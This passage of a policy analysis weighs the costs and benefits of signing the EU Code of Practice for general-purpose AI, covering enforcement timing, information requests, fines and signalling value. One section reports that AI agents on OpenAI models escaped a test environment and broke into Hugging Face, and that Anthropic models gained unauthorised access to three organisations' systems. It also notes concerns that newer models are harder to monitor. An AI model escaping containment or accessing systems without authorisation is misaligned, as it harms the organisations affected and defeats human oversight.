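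This benefit was smaller than it sounds, because under paragraph 115 of the guidelines the Commission could not take enforcement action against any provider before 2 August 2026. Scannell and Moore, who wrote before the guidelines appeared, were right that non-signatories had legal duties at once, but the "immediate legal risk" they described did not include a fine from the Commission.

Most of the other help in the guidelines was open to every provider too:

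- The European Commission accepted that companies might not be able to carry out all their measures at first, whether these came from the Code or were alternatives to it.
- It invited any provider that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office and explain how and when it would comply.
- It promised particular consideration to companies about to release their first model with systemic risk.
- It did not require companies to retrain models already on the market where this was impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclosed and justified the omission.

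Mätzler's experience is consistent with this. He writes that supervision before August 2026 was "very cooperative", and does not distinguish between clients that had signed and those that had not. His firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office, so his account is first-hand but limited to his own clients' cases.

The AI Office offered to work closely "in particular" with companies that followed the Code, so that their new models could reach the EU market without delay. Early answers from the Office, especially on Article 55, could be valuable to a company about to release a model. Non-signatories could also contact the Office, so signatories' advantage was priority, and public evidence does not show how much faster they received help.

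The promise could also affect the size of a later fine, which depends partly on how long the breach lasted, according to Mondaq. If a breach began in late 2025 and continued past August 2026, a signatory could argue that the Commission had agreed not to hold the first months against it, while a non-signatory would have no such statement to cite. A signatory would not need this argument for a breach that ended before August 2026, since the Commission says in paragraph 115 that it will fine providers that "are not fully compliant on that date".

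This leniency ended when the enforcement powers took effect, and the Commission makes no exception for signatories. A company that signs now receives none.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. It probably sent the first requests on Monday 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, who is likely to have seen one, although it may have sent some later that week. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which Boursorama (2026) quoted.

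The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Mondaq states that the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for ignoring a request, but Euractiv reports that the provider risks a fine only if it also ignores a second one. A request is a way to gather facts and does not mean that the company has broken the law.

The AI Office asked about two subjects. From developers of the most advanced models, it wanted to know:

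- how they prevent people, or an AI system, from stealing the model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The other requests concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv had already found that many of the required summaries of training content contained little information and that some developers had published none. The Office asked more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules.

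Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent the copyright requests to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. According to Mondaq, the recipients had done neither. Neither account makes signing the Code a criterion. A non-signatory could have avoided a request by publishing its summary and answering the AI Office's informal letters, and a signatory that did neither could have received one.

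Arab 48 reported that the recipients included Chinese companies, but little else is known about them. The requests went to more than 30 companies, and the published list of signatories had only 22 names in early August, including xAI, so at least nine recipients must not have been on it. The Commission could in theory have sent all the copyright requests to non-signatories.

It is also unclear whether Meta received a request. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked them. In August, Virkkunen said that the safety questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them. In November, she told journalists that the request had gone to all the main AI companies and that all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Taken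 literally, her November statement probably includes Meta, but she did not name the company.

### Did signatories receive lighter treatment?

The safety requests are the better test of the Commission's promise, because some signatories appear to have received them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the whole Code. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds from that report that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it found the documents insufficient. She says her outlet had not verified this. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones.

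If the report is accurate, a company that had signed the Code and cooperated voluntarily still received a formal request. This is consistent with the Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Code's safety chapter covers security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, so asking about them is a natural way to check adherence.

It is unclear whether signing the Code narrowed what the AI Office asked. Virkkunen has described the safety questions as a single set, and in October she told the AI Act's panel of scientific advisers that they had gone to makers of the most advanced models around the world. If signatories and non-signatories received the same questions, the Office was not treating the two groups differently at this first stage. But the texts of the requests are not public. A signatory may have been able to answer with documents it had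 already written for the Code, while a non-signatory might have had to write its answers from scratch. In that case, signing would have saved work without reducing the number of questions.

Virkkunen's only stated criterion for leaving companies out was close dialogue. Signatories have more opportunities for this because they can meet the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, so signing may have helped some companies indirectly. A non-signatory could get the same benefit by talking to the Office on its own initiative, as the guidelines encourage all providers to do.

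The AI Office seems to have chosen its first targets by how serious the problem was. Two days before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office would probably begin with priority issues that were widespread among all providers, such as safety and security. Both sets of requests match that forecast.

### The follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

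OpenAI and Anthropic drew further attention because of what their models had done. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did about the incidents |
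|---|---|
| 1 September | Its spokesperson said it was in close contact with both companies and took the incidents very seriously |
| October | It asked both companies for information about the incidents |
| 6 November | It sent both companies more specific questions |
| 24 November | It received their replies |
| 4 December | It was reportedly planning formal proceedings, but confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies |

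The October entry is based on Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The date of the replies comes from *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), published by KultureGeek, a small French technology site, which reported that each company received two requests.

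In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires. She complained that these did not give the Commission a full picture, and that it had learned of some incidents from the press. She was speaking about the industry in general, so her remark does not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic failed to report anything.

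The Commission offers signatories increased trust because they are transparent, yet two of the most prominent signatories had not given it all the information it wanted. When a serious incident occurred, the AI Office asked them for more even though they had signed the Code.

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. If the Commission goes ahead, two signatories will be among the first companies to face formal proceedings under these rules. The obvious reason for choosing these two is that their models broke into other organisations' systems, so the choice is not evidence that signing attracts investigations. Both companies would have had the same legal duties if they had refused to sign.

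The Act may not cover the incidents. Constantin reports that some lawyers think it doesn't apply to testing, because it exempts models still in research. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen has defended a broad reading, saying that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

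The Code could matter in that dispute but would not settle it. The AI Office can ask OpenAI and Anthropic how they carried out the Code's security commitment and compare their answers with the promises in their own safety frameworks. With a non-signatory, it would have only the general wording of Article 55 and whatever the company had chosen to report. Signing gives the Commission more evidence but does not extend the law, so the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act to impose a fine.

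By early December 2026, no comparable step against a named non-signatory had become public. This is weak evidence that non-signatories face less scrutiny, because the AI Office does not publish its correspondence, and none of the more than 30 companies that received requests about copyright had been publicly identified. Virkkunen also said that other developers had had incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, but she did not name them or say whether they had signed the Code.

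## Comparing the cost of signing with the cost of staying out

The AI Act imposes many of the same costs on a developer whether or not it signs the Code, so the comparison should include only what signing changes. A company that had no model documentation in 2025 must pay to write it either way, so that cost has no bearing on whether to sign, even if it is the largest item in the company's compliance budget.

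What remains fits into a short formula:

V = S + F + C − H

V is the net value of signing in euros. If it is above zero, signing is the cheaper choice. The other terms are:

- S, the saving in compliance cost: what the company would spend on designing, explaining and defending its own measures, minus what it would spend on showing that it follows the Code.
- F, the reduction in expected fines: the expected fine outside the Code minus the expected fine inside it. An expected fine is the probability of a fine multiplied by its likely size.
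- C, the commercial value of the signature: the extra profit from customers who prefer or require a signatory.
- H, the cost of being held to specific commitments: what the company spends on measures that it would not otherwise have taken, plus the profit it loses if one of them delays a release.

All four terms should cover the same period. A sensible choice is the time until harmonised standards are available, because every provider can then use them instead of the Code. S and F can be negative, for example if a company already has its own well-documented system and would have to rewrite it to match the Code.

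### Which costs signing changes

The table sorts the main costs by who bears them.

| Area | Every provider | Only a signatory | Only a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Writing it and keeping it current; the public training summary | Replying to downstream providers within 14 days | Setting its own procedures and defending them |
| Copyright | A policy that respects opt-outs | A complaints contact; automatic notices about crawlers | Choosing which opt-out signals to respect and defending the choice |
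| Systemic risk | Evaluation, safeguards, security, incident reports | Outside evaluators; fixed deadlines; an approved framework before release | Designing a process and arguing that it satisfies Article 55 |
| Dealing with the AI Office | Answering formal requests | Studying each new version of the Code | Explaining its measures from scratch; possibly more requests |

Some items could change columns. For example, if the AI Office adopts Virkkunen's reading that the Act itself requires external testing, non-signatories would also have to pay outside evaluators, and H would be smaller.

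External evaluation is one of the clearer extra costs for a signatory with a systemic-risk model. The Code waives it for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, but Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, suspect that the waiver will matter little. Developers want each release to differ from the last, so external evaluation may become normal for new models.

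Future versions of the Code could make signing more burdensome. Torchio and Goodger, writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, want the review due in 2027 to make companies share interim model reports before release. They also want protection for whistleblowers, a longer list of systemic risks, and copyright measures that go beyond web crawling. These proposals come from outside the Commission, and a signatory can decline a new version. But it would still have to decide whether to accept it, and its old signature might then count for less.

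The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes non-signatories' alternative means of proving compliance as "possibly more burdensome and time-consuming". The "possibly" is fair because the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden without quantifying it.

Complying with a request for access to a model could cost a company more than complying with a request for documents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Engineers would have to set up this access without weakening the company's security.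 Signatories can receive such requests too, so the cost of staying out includes only any additional requests a company receives because it didn't sign.

### What the published estimates measure

There appears to be no published estimate of what the Code itself costs. The Code gives no figure either. It states only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* points out.

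The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) contains the most detailed cost calculation for general-purpose models. It estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, a European Parliament proposal that never became law in that form. The proposal required evaluation by the company and by independent experts, technical documentation, and a quality management system (written procedures for checking the company's own work).

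| Training compute (operations) | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total per model | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

For internal evaluation, the Future Society assumed five extra full-time staff on San Francisco salaries for three months, and longer for larger models. For external evaluation, it assumed $3,000 a day for each expert, a fixed fee of €30,000, and staff time to support the evaluators. It also assumed a 10% chance that a company would fail an evaluation and have to repeat it for a model trained with 10^24 operations, and a 90% chance at 10^26. It took the cost of documentation and quality management from the Commission's 2021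 work on high-risk AI systems.

The Future Society concluded that compliance costs were negligible and recommended stricter rules. It assumed high salaries, but it also assumed a high total investment, which makes compliance costs look smaller by comparison. It assigned every model €41.4 million of labour, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, that is about two-thirds of the total investment. If a small developer spent €5 million on labour instead, the same compliance bill would exceed 3% of its investment. The bill less than doubles when training compute grows a hundredfold, so the smallest developers bear the largest burden relative to their size.

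The final Act relieves those developers of much of it. A provider below the systemic-risk threshold does not have to carry out the evaluations in Article 55, and Article 53 does not require a quality management system. The only item left from the estimate is technical documentation, which the Commission had priced at €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk system. The Future Society did not estimate the cost of a copyright policy.

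For larger developers, the external evaluation column comes closest to estimating a cost that the Code adds. It suggests €138,000 to €410,000 per model. But academics and non-profit groups carried out most such evaluations in 2023, so there was little market pricing to observe. The calculation also omits the Code's security measures, incident reports and regular updates after release, so it can't be used to estimate H.

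Other estimates would overstate the cost of signing because they cover the AI Act as a whole, and most of the Act's requirements apply to both signatories and non-signatories. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk AI system into compliance would cost about $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, and of an overhead of up to 17% on development costs.

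### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the rule on fines for model providers. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts meet at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. Below that point the ceiling stays at €15 million however small the company is:

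| Annual turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

A fine at the ceiling would probably bankrupt the first company. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, which makes such a fine unlikely, but it sets no lower ceiling for small firms.

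For the largest mid-tier developers, the maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, is billions of dollars. In the last financial year each had completed when the Code came out, Microsoft had revenue of about $282 billion (the year to June 2025), Amazon $638 billion and Meta $165 billion (both 2024). Three percent comes to about $8.5 billion for Microsoft, $19.1 billion for Amazon and $4.9 billion for Meta. The actual maximums are likely to be higher, because a fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. Amazon's is the highest largely because its turnover includes its online shop, which has little to do with its AI models.

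The ceiling is the same for signatories and non-signatories. Signing can therefore change F only by making a fine less likely or smaller.

Article 101 of the Act obliges the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets the size of a fine, which goes a little further than the "may" in the Commission's guidelines. The article doesn't specify how much these commitments should reduce the fine. The Commission must also take into account commitments that a company offers during an investigation under Article 93(3). A non-signatory could therefore earn some credit later by promising specific improvements once the Commission has raised a concern.

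The likelihood of a fine is harder to judge. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and a signatory with good records can more easily show that it took care. But besides fining a company for breaching the duties on models, the Commission can impose fines up to the same ceiling for failing to answer a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to correct a problem. A non-signatory that receives more requests has more chances to make such a mistake, even if its model meets every requirement. Article 101 makes no exception for a first request, although Euractiv reported that a company would risk a fine only if it ignored a second one.

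In early December 2026, the first formal proceedings were still only planned, so there were no past fines from which to estimate the probability of being fined. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official spoke of a "constructive dialogue" with providers shortly before enforcement began. Researchers and campaign groups were urging the Commission to use its powers early. Soares also describes pressure against enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. An American developer might reasonably conclude either that fines will be rare or that its own will be large.

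Torchio and Goodger warned in 2025 that the AI Office had too few staff to enforce the rules effectively. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel the Office has since opened for people who work with model providers to report problems. The channel makes breaches by both signatories and non-signatories easier to detect. Employees of signatories may recognise breaches more easily, because they can compare what their company does with the specific promises in the Code.

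### The power to take a model off the market

Developers risk more than a fine. If they answer the AI Office's requests inadequately, the office can evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq explains.

The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. Its implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The regulation makes no exception for signatories.

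Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He argued that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Veeam sells data-protection products, so he has some interest in companies taking the risk seriously, but his argument holds up arithmetically for many mid-tier firms. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €500 million and earns €200 million of it from EU customers who use one model. If it had to withdraw that model for six months, it would lose about €100 million in sales, nearly seven times its maximum fine.

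F should include this loss as well as the fine. A developer should multiply the probability of a restriction by the profit it would lose, then estimate how much signing would change that probability. The companies' annual reports help little with this calculation because they do not report EU revenue separately.

| Company | Closest published figure | Share of revenue | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
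| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $137 billion from all countries outside the United States | 49% | Any split between the EU and the rest of the world |
| Amazon, 2024 | $41 billion from Germany | 6% | Other EU countries, which fall within $94 billion for the "rest of world" |
| Meta, 2024 | $38 billion from Europe | 23% | Any split between EU and non-EU countries in Europe |

Based on the figures, Amazon's EU share is between 6% and 21%. Meta's European share is an upper limit on its EU share, and Microsoft's figure is too broad to be useful.

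None of these figures measures how much of a company's EU income depends on its own AI models. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and a restriction on a Llama model would not by itself stop it from selling advertisements in Europe. The restriction would affect the assistant and other features that use the model, but Meta does not separately report how much they contribute to revenue. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their cloud services, but they also offer other developers' models, and some customers could switch to those. A small company that sells access to a single model stands to lose a larger share of its income than any of these three.

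Some developers can also limit the loss by withholding a model from the EU, though they would lose users and sales there.

### How long the risk lasts

The Commission has five years to fine a model provider under Article 10 of its implementing regulation. For a continuing breach, the period begins on the day the breach ends. The five years restart if the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot normally exceed ten years, not counting time spent in the Court of Justice.

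If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, for example, the Commission would have until about 1 March 2032 to act. If it sent a request for information about the breach on 1 March 2030, it would have until 2035. Further requests could extend the deadline, but not beyond 2037 without a court case. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

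The same time limits apply to signatories and non-signatories, and both have a reason to keep their records for the full ten years. A company that receives more requests will tend to remain exposed for longer, so the difference in scrutiny could matter years after a breach.

A separate draft from October 2026 is easy to confuse with these rules because it would also give the Commission five years to impose a fine, with restarts and a ten-year limit (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). But the draft covers proceedings about AI systems, the products that people use, and does not change the time limits for fines on model providers under Article 101. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) also treats it as a draft about systems.

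The draft still matters to some developers, because it covers AI features in very large online platforms and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It probably covers Meta's assistant in Facebook. The Code covers duties on models, so signing it would not remove that exposure. The draft therefore should not affect F.

### When signing stops being cheaper

Invented figures can show which assumptions matter most. In this example, a developer with a systemic-risk model and a turnover of €50 billion expects signing to save it €1 million in compliance work but require €3 million in measures it would not otherwise take. If it stays out, it estimates a 2% chance of a €500 million fine, or an expected fine of €10 million. If it signs, it assumes a 1% chance of a €400 million fine, or an expected fine of €4 million. F, the reduction in the expected fine from signing, is therefore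 €6 million. The table leaves out commercial value and the risk of a restriction.

| Assumption (€ million) | S | F | H | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 6 | 3 | +4 |
| Signing makes no difference to fines | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| No difference to fines, but the company already does most of what the Code requires | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| The Code delays a release, at a cost of €10 million in profit | 1 | 6 | 13 | −6 |
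| The company's reports make a breach easier to prove, so its chance of a fine inside the Code is 3% | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 |

The result depends most on how the Commission will treat signatories and whether the Code will delay a release, neither of which the company can look up. If signing left the probability of a fine at 2% and only cut its size by a fifth, F would be €2 million and the two routes would cost the same.

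The third row shows why two companies of the same size can reach different decisions. The more of the Code a company already follows, the less it has to change if it signs. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in an earlier draft of the Code with what leading developers already did voluntarily.

The last row follows from the Code's reporting requirements. A signatory with a systemic-risk model gives the AI Office detailed reports, which could expose a failure that the Office might otherwise have missed. A non-signatory must report its measures too, so signing may add little to this risk. A company confident in its own safety work has little reason to worry about it.

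For a small developer, fines hardly affect the calculation unless it fears the worst case. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 million would save €60,000 in legal work by signing and spend €25,000 on following the Code's procedures. Suppose it also estimates a 1% chance of a €500,000 fine if it stays out and a 0.5% chance of a €400,000 fine if it signs. Signing then reduces its expected fines, F, by only €3,000. In total, signing is worth €38,000, nearly all of it because the company doesn't have to design and defend its own approach.

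That advantage disappears easily. If the company released its model under a qualifying open-source licence, most of the documentation duties would not apply, and signing would save it much less. If the crawling rules required it to rebuild a dataset for €200,000, signing would leave it €162,000 worse off. It should count that cost only if copyright law would have let it keep the old dataset, because otherwise it would have to pay whether or not it signed.

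Expected values also understate what a small company might pay to lower its risk of a fine. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a €15 million fine adds only €15,000 to the expected cost, but the company might not survive it. Its owners could sensibly spend more than €15,000 on signing if they believed it would reduce that risk.

A developer can sign each chapter separately, so it can also calculate V for each one. A company that already manages systemic risk much as the Code requires, but collects training data in ways that the copyright chapter would restrict, could find V positive for the Safety and Security chapter and negative for the copyright chapter. It could then sign only the first, as xAI did, though the formula is not evidence that xAI reasoned this way. A signatory can also withdraw if H turns out higher than it expected, which limits its losses.

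## What the signature tells customers, regulators and rivals

The commercial value of signing depends on what others conclude from it. Customers, investors and publishers see little of what happens inside a developer, so they may treat a signature as evidence that the company will keep the rules. Economists call such evidence a signal. It is informative only if sending it costs more for a firm that does not intend to comply than for one that does. A long warranty on a washing machine works as a signal because a maker of unreliable machines would have to pay for many repairs. If both kinds of firm can send a signal at little cost, both will send it and buyers will learn nothing.

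### Does signing deter firms that will not comply?

Signing the Code costs almost nothing at first, and withdrawing is free. Only companies that keep their promises pay to carry them out, so a company that plans to ignore them can be deterred from signing only by what it would lose if someone found out.

B is what a firm gains by signing, and H, as before, is the cost of being held to the commitments. An honest firm signs if B exceeds H. A dishonest firm stays away only if its expected loss (the probability of exposure multiplied by the damage) exceeds B. That loss should include only what signing adds, because the Commission can fine a non-signatory for the same breach of the Act. The figures in this table are invented.

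| Developer | B | H | Dishonest firm's expected loss | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no systemic-risk model | €50,000 | €25,000 | 1% of €500,000 = €5,000 | Both kinds of firm |
| Large, with a systemic-risk model | €5 million | €3 million | 10% of €100 million = €10 million | Only the honest firm |

Among the signatories, only developers of systemic-risk models have to file reports with the AI Office. These reports contain specific promises that the Office can check, so these developers are more likely than small firms to be caught if they break their commitments. Their signatures are therefore probably more informative, though how much more depends on how closely the Office reads the reports.

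Companies can withdraw from the code freely, which makes a signature a weaker signal. A company that expects trouble can leave beforehand, although leaving would not undo an earlier breach of the AI Act. Even a reliable signature would show only what a company intends, because a small firm may sign sincerely and then lack the staff to do what it promised.

### What each audience can learn

**Business customers** that build on a model are entitled to its documentation whether or not the developer signed, so a signature adds little more than a 14-day deadline for answering further requests. A customer with enough bargaining power could put the same deadline in its contract and enforce it directly, which it cannot do under the Code.

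*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The three highest scores went to companies that sell mainly to other businesses: IBM with 95, WRITER with 72 and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs with 66. IBM and WRITER signed the Code, but AI21 Labs did not. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want details about training data and risks because they take on some of the risk themselves. If so, a customer could learn more by asking for those details before buying than by checking whether the developer signed the Code.

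**Public buyers** have at least one guide that counts the signature. Bundesdruckerei, a company owned by the German state, built a benchmark to help public bodies choose language models. A Code signature is one of its 21 transparency criteria and earns 2 of 42 points (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *MÖVE*), which would give a signatory a small advantage with a buyer that used the scores. But the benchmark is not a procurement rule. Dalerci and colleagues write from their own experience that German public bodies rarely choose models systematically, and that media coverage and a preference for providers from particular countries often decide the choice.

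*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require audits when they buy AI from the most advanced developers. Independent experts would inspect confidential information and check the company's claims about safety and security. Signing the Code could not replace such an audit, so the signature would be less useful under this proposal. The proposal is not evidence that buyers already ask for a signature in tenders or contracts, so a developer should be cautious about counting extra sales as a benefit of signing until its own customers ask for one.

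The AI Office relies least on the signature, since it can demand documents from any developer, whether or not it signed. The code's specific commitments are probably more useful to the Office than the signature itself, despite the Commission's talk of "increased trust".

**Investors and insurers** want to know whether a developer could face a costly accident or a dispute with regulators. They can infer from a signature that the company has chosen the route the Commission prefers, but not whether its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the lower ones auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Signing the Code involves no outside check, though systemic-risk models normally need one later.

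**Rights holders** learn from the signature what a company has promised about crawling and complaints, but not whether their works are in the training data. OpenAI and Mistral both signed, but on how companies acquire data, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI 8% of the available points and Mistral none. The public summary of training content that every provider must release is more relevant to a publisher.

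### Why refusal becomes more visible

Each new signature makes the remaining refusals easier to notice, but not always more informative. Suppose 12 of 20 developers comply with the Act. If only three compliant firms and one non-compliant firm have signed the Code, nine of the 16 non-signatories comply. That is 56%, close to the 60% for the whole group, so a missing signature is very weak evidence of non-compliance.

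Now suppose that 11 compliant firms and one non-compliant firm sign. Only one of the eight firms that haven't signed complies, so a customer would have good reason to be suspicious of them. But if signing is so easy that seven of the eight non-compliant firms sign, only two firms refuse, and one of them complies. Everyone would notice those two, but their refusal would be weak evidence of bad conduct.

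Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose other members at the time of the Index were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five signed the Code, so Meta's absence would have stood out even if it had said nothing, and a rival competing for the same European customer can point to it. Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list, but they attract less attention because they didn't publicly refuse and aren't part of a similar group whose other members signed.

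A developer that refuses to sign might have weak safeguards, or it might have good ones and object to particular measures. Customers should draw different conclusions in each case, but they can't tell which applies from the missing signature.

### Do signatories behave differently?

Wan et al. and Dalerci et al. both compared signatories with non-signatories by what they make public. This is an imperfect test of the Code, which requires companies to publish little, so a signatory could carry out every measure and still score badly.

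The Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The eight that signed the Code, including xAI, averaged roughly 45 points, 11.2 more than the five non-signatories, which averaged roughly 34. Most of the difference came from "downstream" disclosures, such as usage policies and monitoring after release.

The groups are so small that a single company can change the gap between them. Excluding IBM reduces the signatories' lead to about 4 points, while excluding AI21 Labs, which scored far higher than the other non-signatories, increases it to about 19. Signatories' scores ranged from 14 for xAI to 95 for IBM. Microsoft and Cohere, which both signed the Code, declined to take part in the Index.

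The way the researchers gathered information also favoured the signatories. Seven companies prepared their own reports and could disclose things they had never published, while the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. Five of the eight signatories wrote their own, but only two of the five non-signatories did. If every company had scored the average for its reporting method, the signatories would still have led by six or seven points.

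The timing makes it unlikely that the Code caused the rest. The companies chose the models for scoring in May 2025, and the first reports were ready in June, before the final Code came out. Wan and colleagues believe that EU policy had "minimal impact" on transparency at that stage. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, helped write the Code, so he had no obvious reason to play down its effect. Wan and colleagues did find one sign of influence on what companies disclose. Google added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code names, to its safety framework.

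The companies that signed did not all become more open, either. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, IBM's score rose by 31 points, while Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Meta's fell from 60 to 31, a smaller drop than Mistral's. The researchers made the indicators stricter between editions, so some of these declines may reflect that change.

The gap is much smaller in the German benchmark. Dalerci and colleagues scored 39 models from 13 providers, taking most of their criteria from the Code's documentation requirements. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points, and those from non-signatories averaged 26.3.

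That lead comes from the two points for the signature itself, which exceed the whole difference of 1.3. Without that criterion, the signatories' average drops to 25.6 and the non-signatories are slightly ahead. The results by subject show where each group did better:

| Subject | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
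| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Business models probably explain much of this pattern. The 18 models from signatories came from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which sell access to models and need usage policies to control what customers do with them. The other group included more open-weight models from research labs, and publishing a model's parameters reveals much about its design. Apertus 70B scored highest, at 38. Its developer, Swiss AI, designed it with the AI Act in mind but is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

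The 18 results are also not fully independent, because a company tends to document its models in similar ways. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out before the Code existed, so the comparison is weak evidence of what these companies have done since they signed.

### What happened after the White House commitments

The eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 have a longer record than the Code. They cover subjects including safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had kept them.

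The research team divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every indicator and agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence. A company could still have kept its promise in private, since only the commitment on public reporting required publication.

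The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 44.6%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, an early signature indicated which companies had the least to change. The study did not compare signatories with non-signatories, so it cannot show whether signing changed any company's conduct.

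Fourteen companies also received the maximum score for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Similarly, a small developer could sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter, never build a systemic-risk model, and truthfully claim to have broken none of its commitments.

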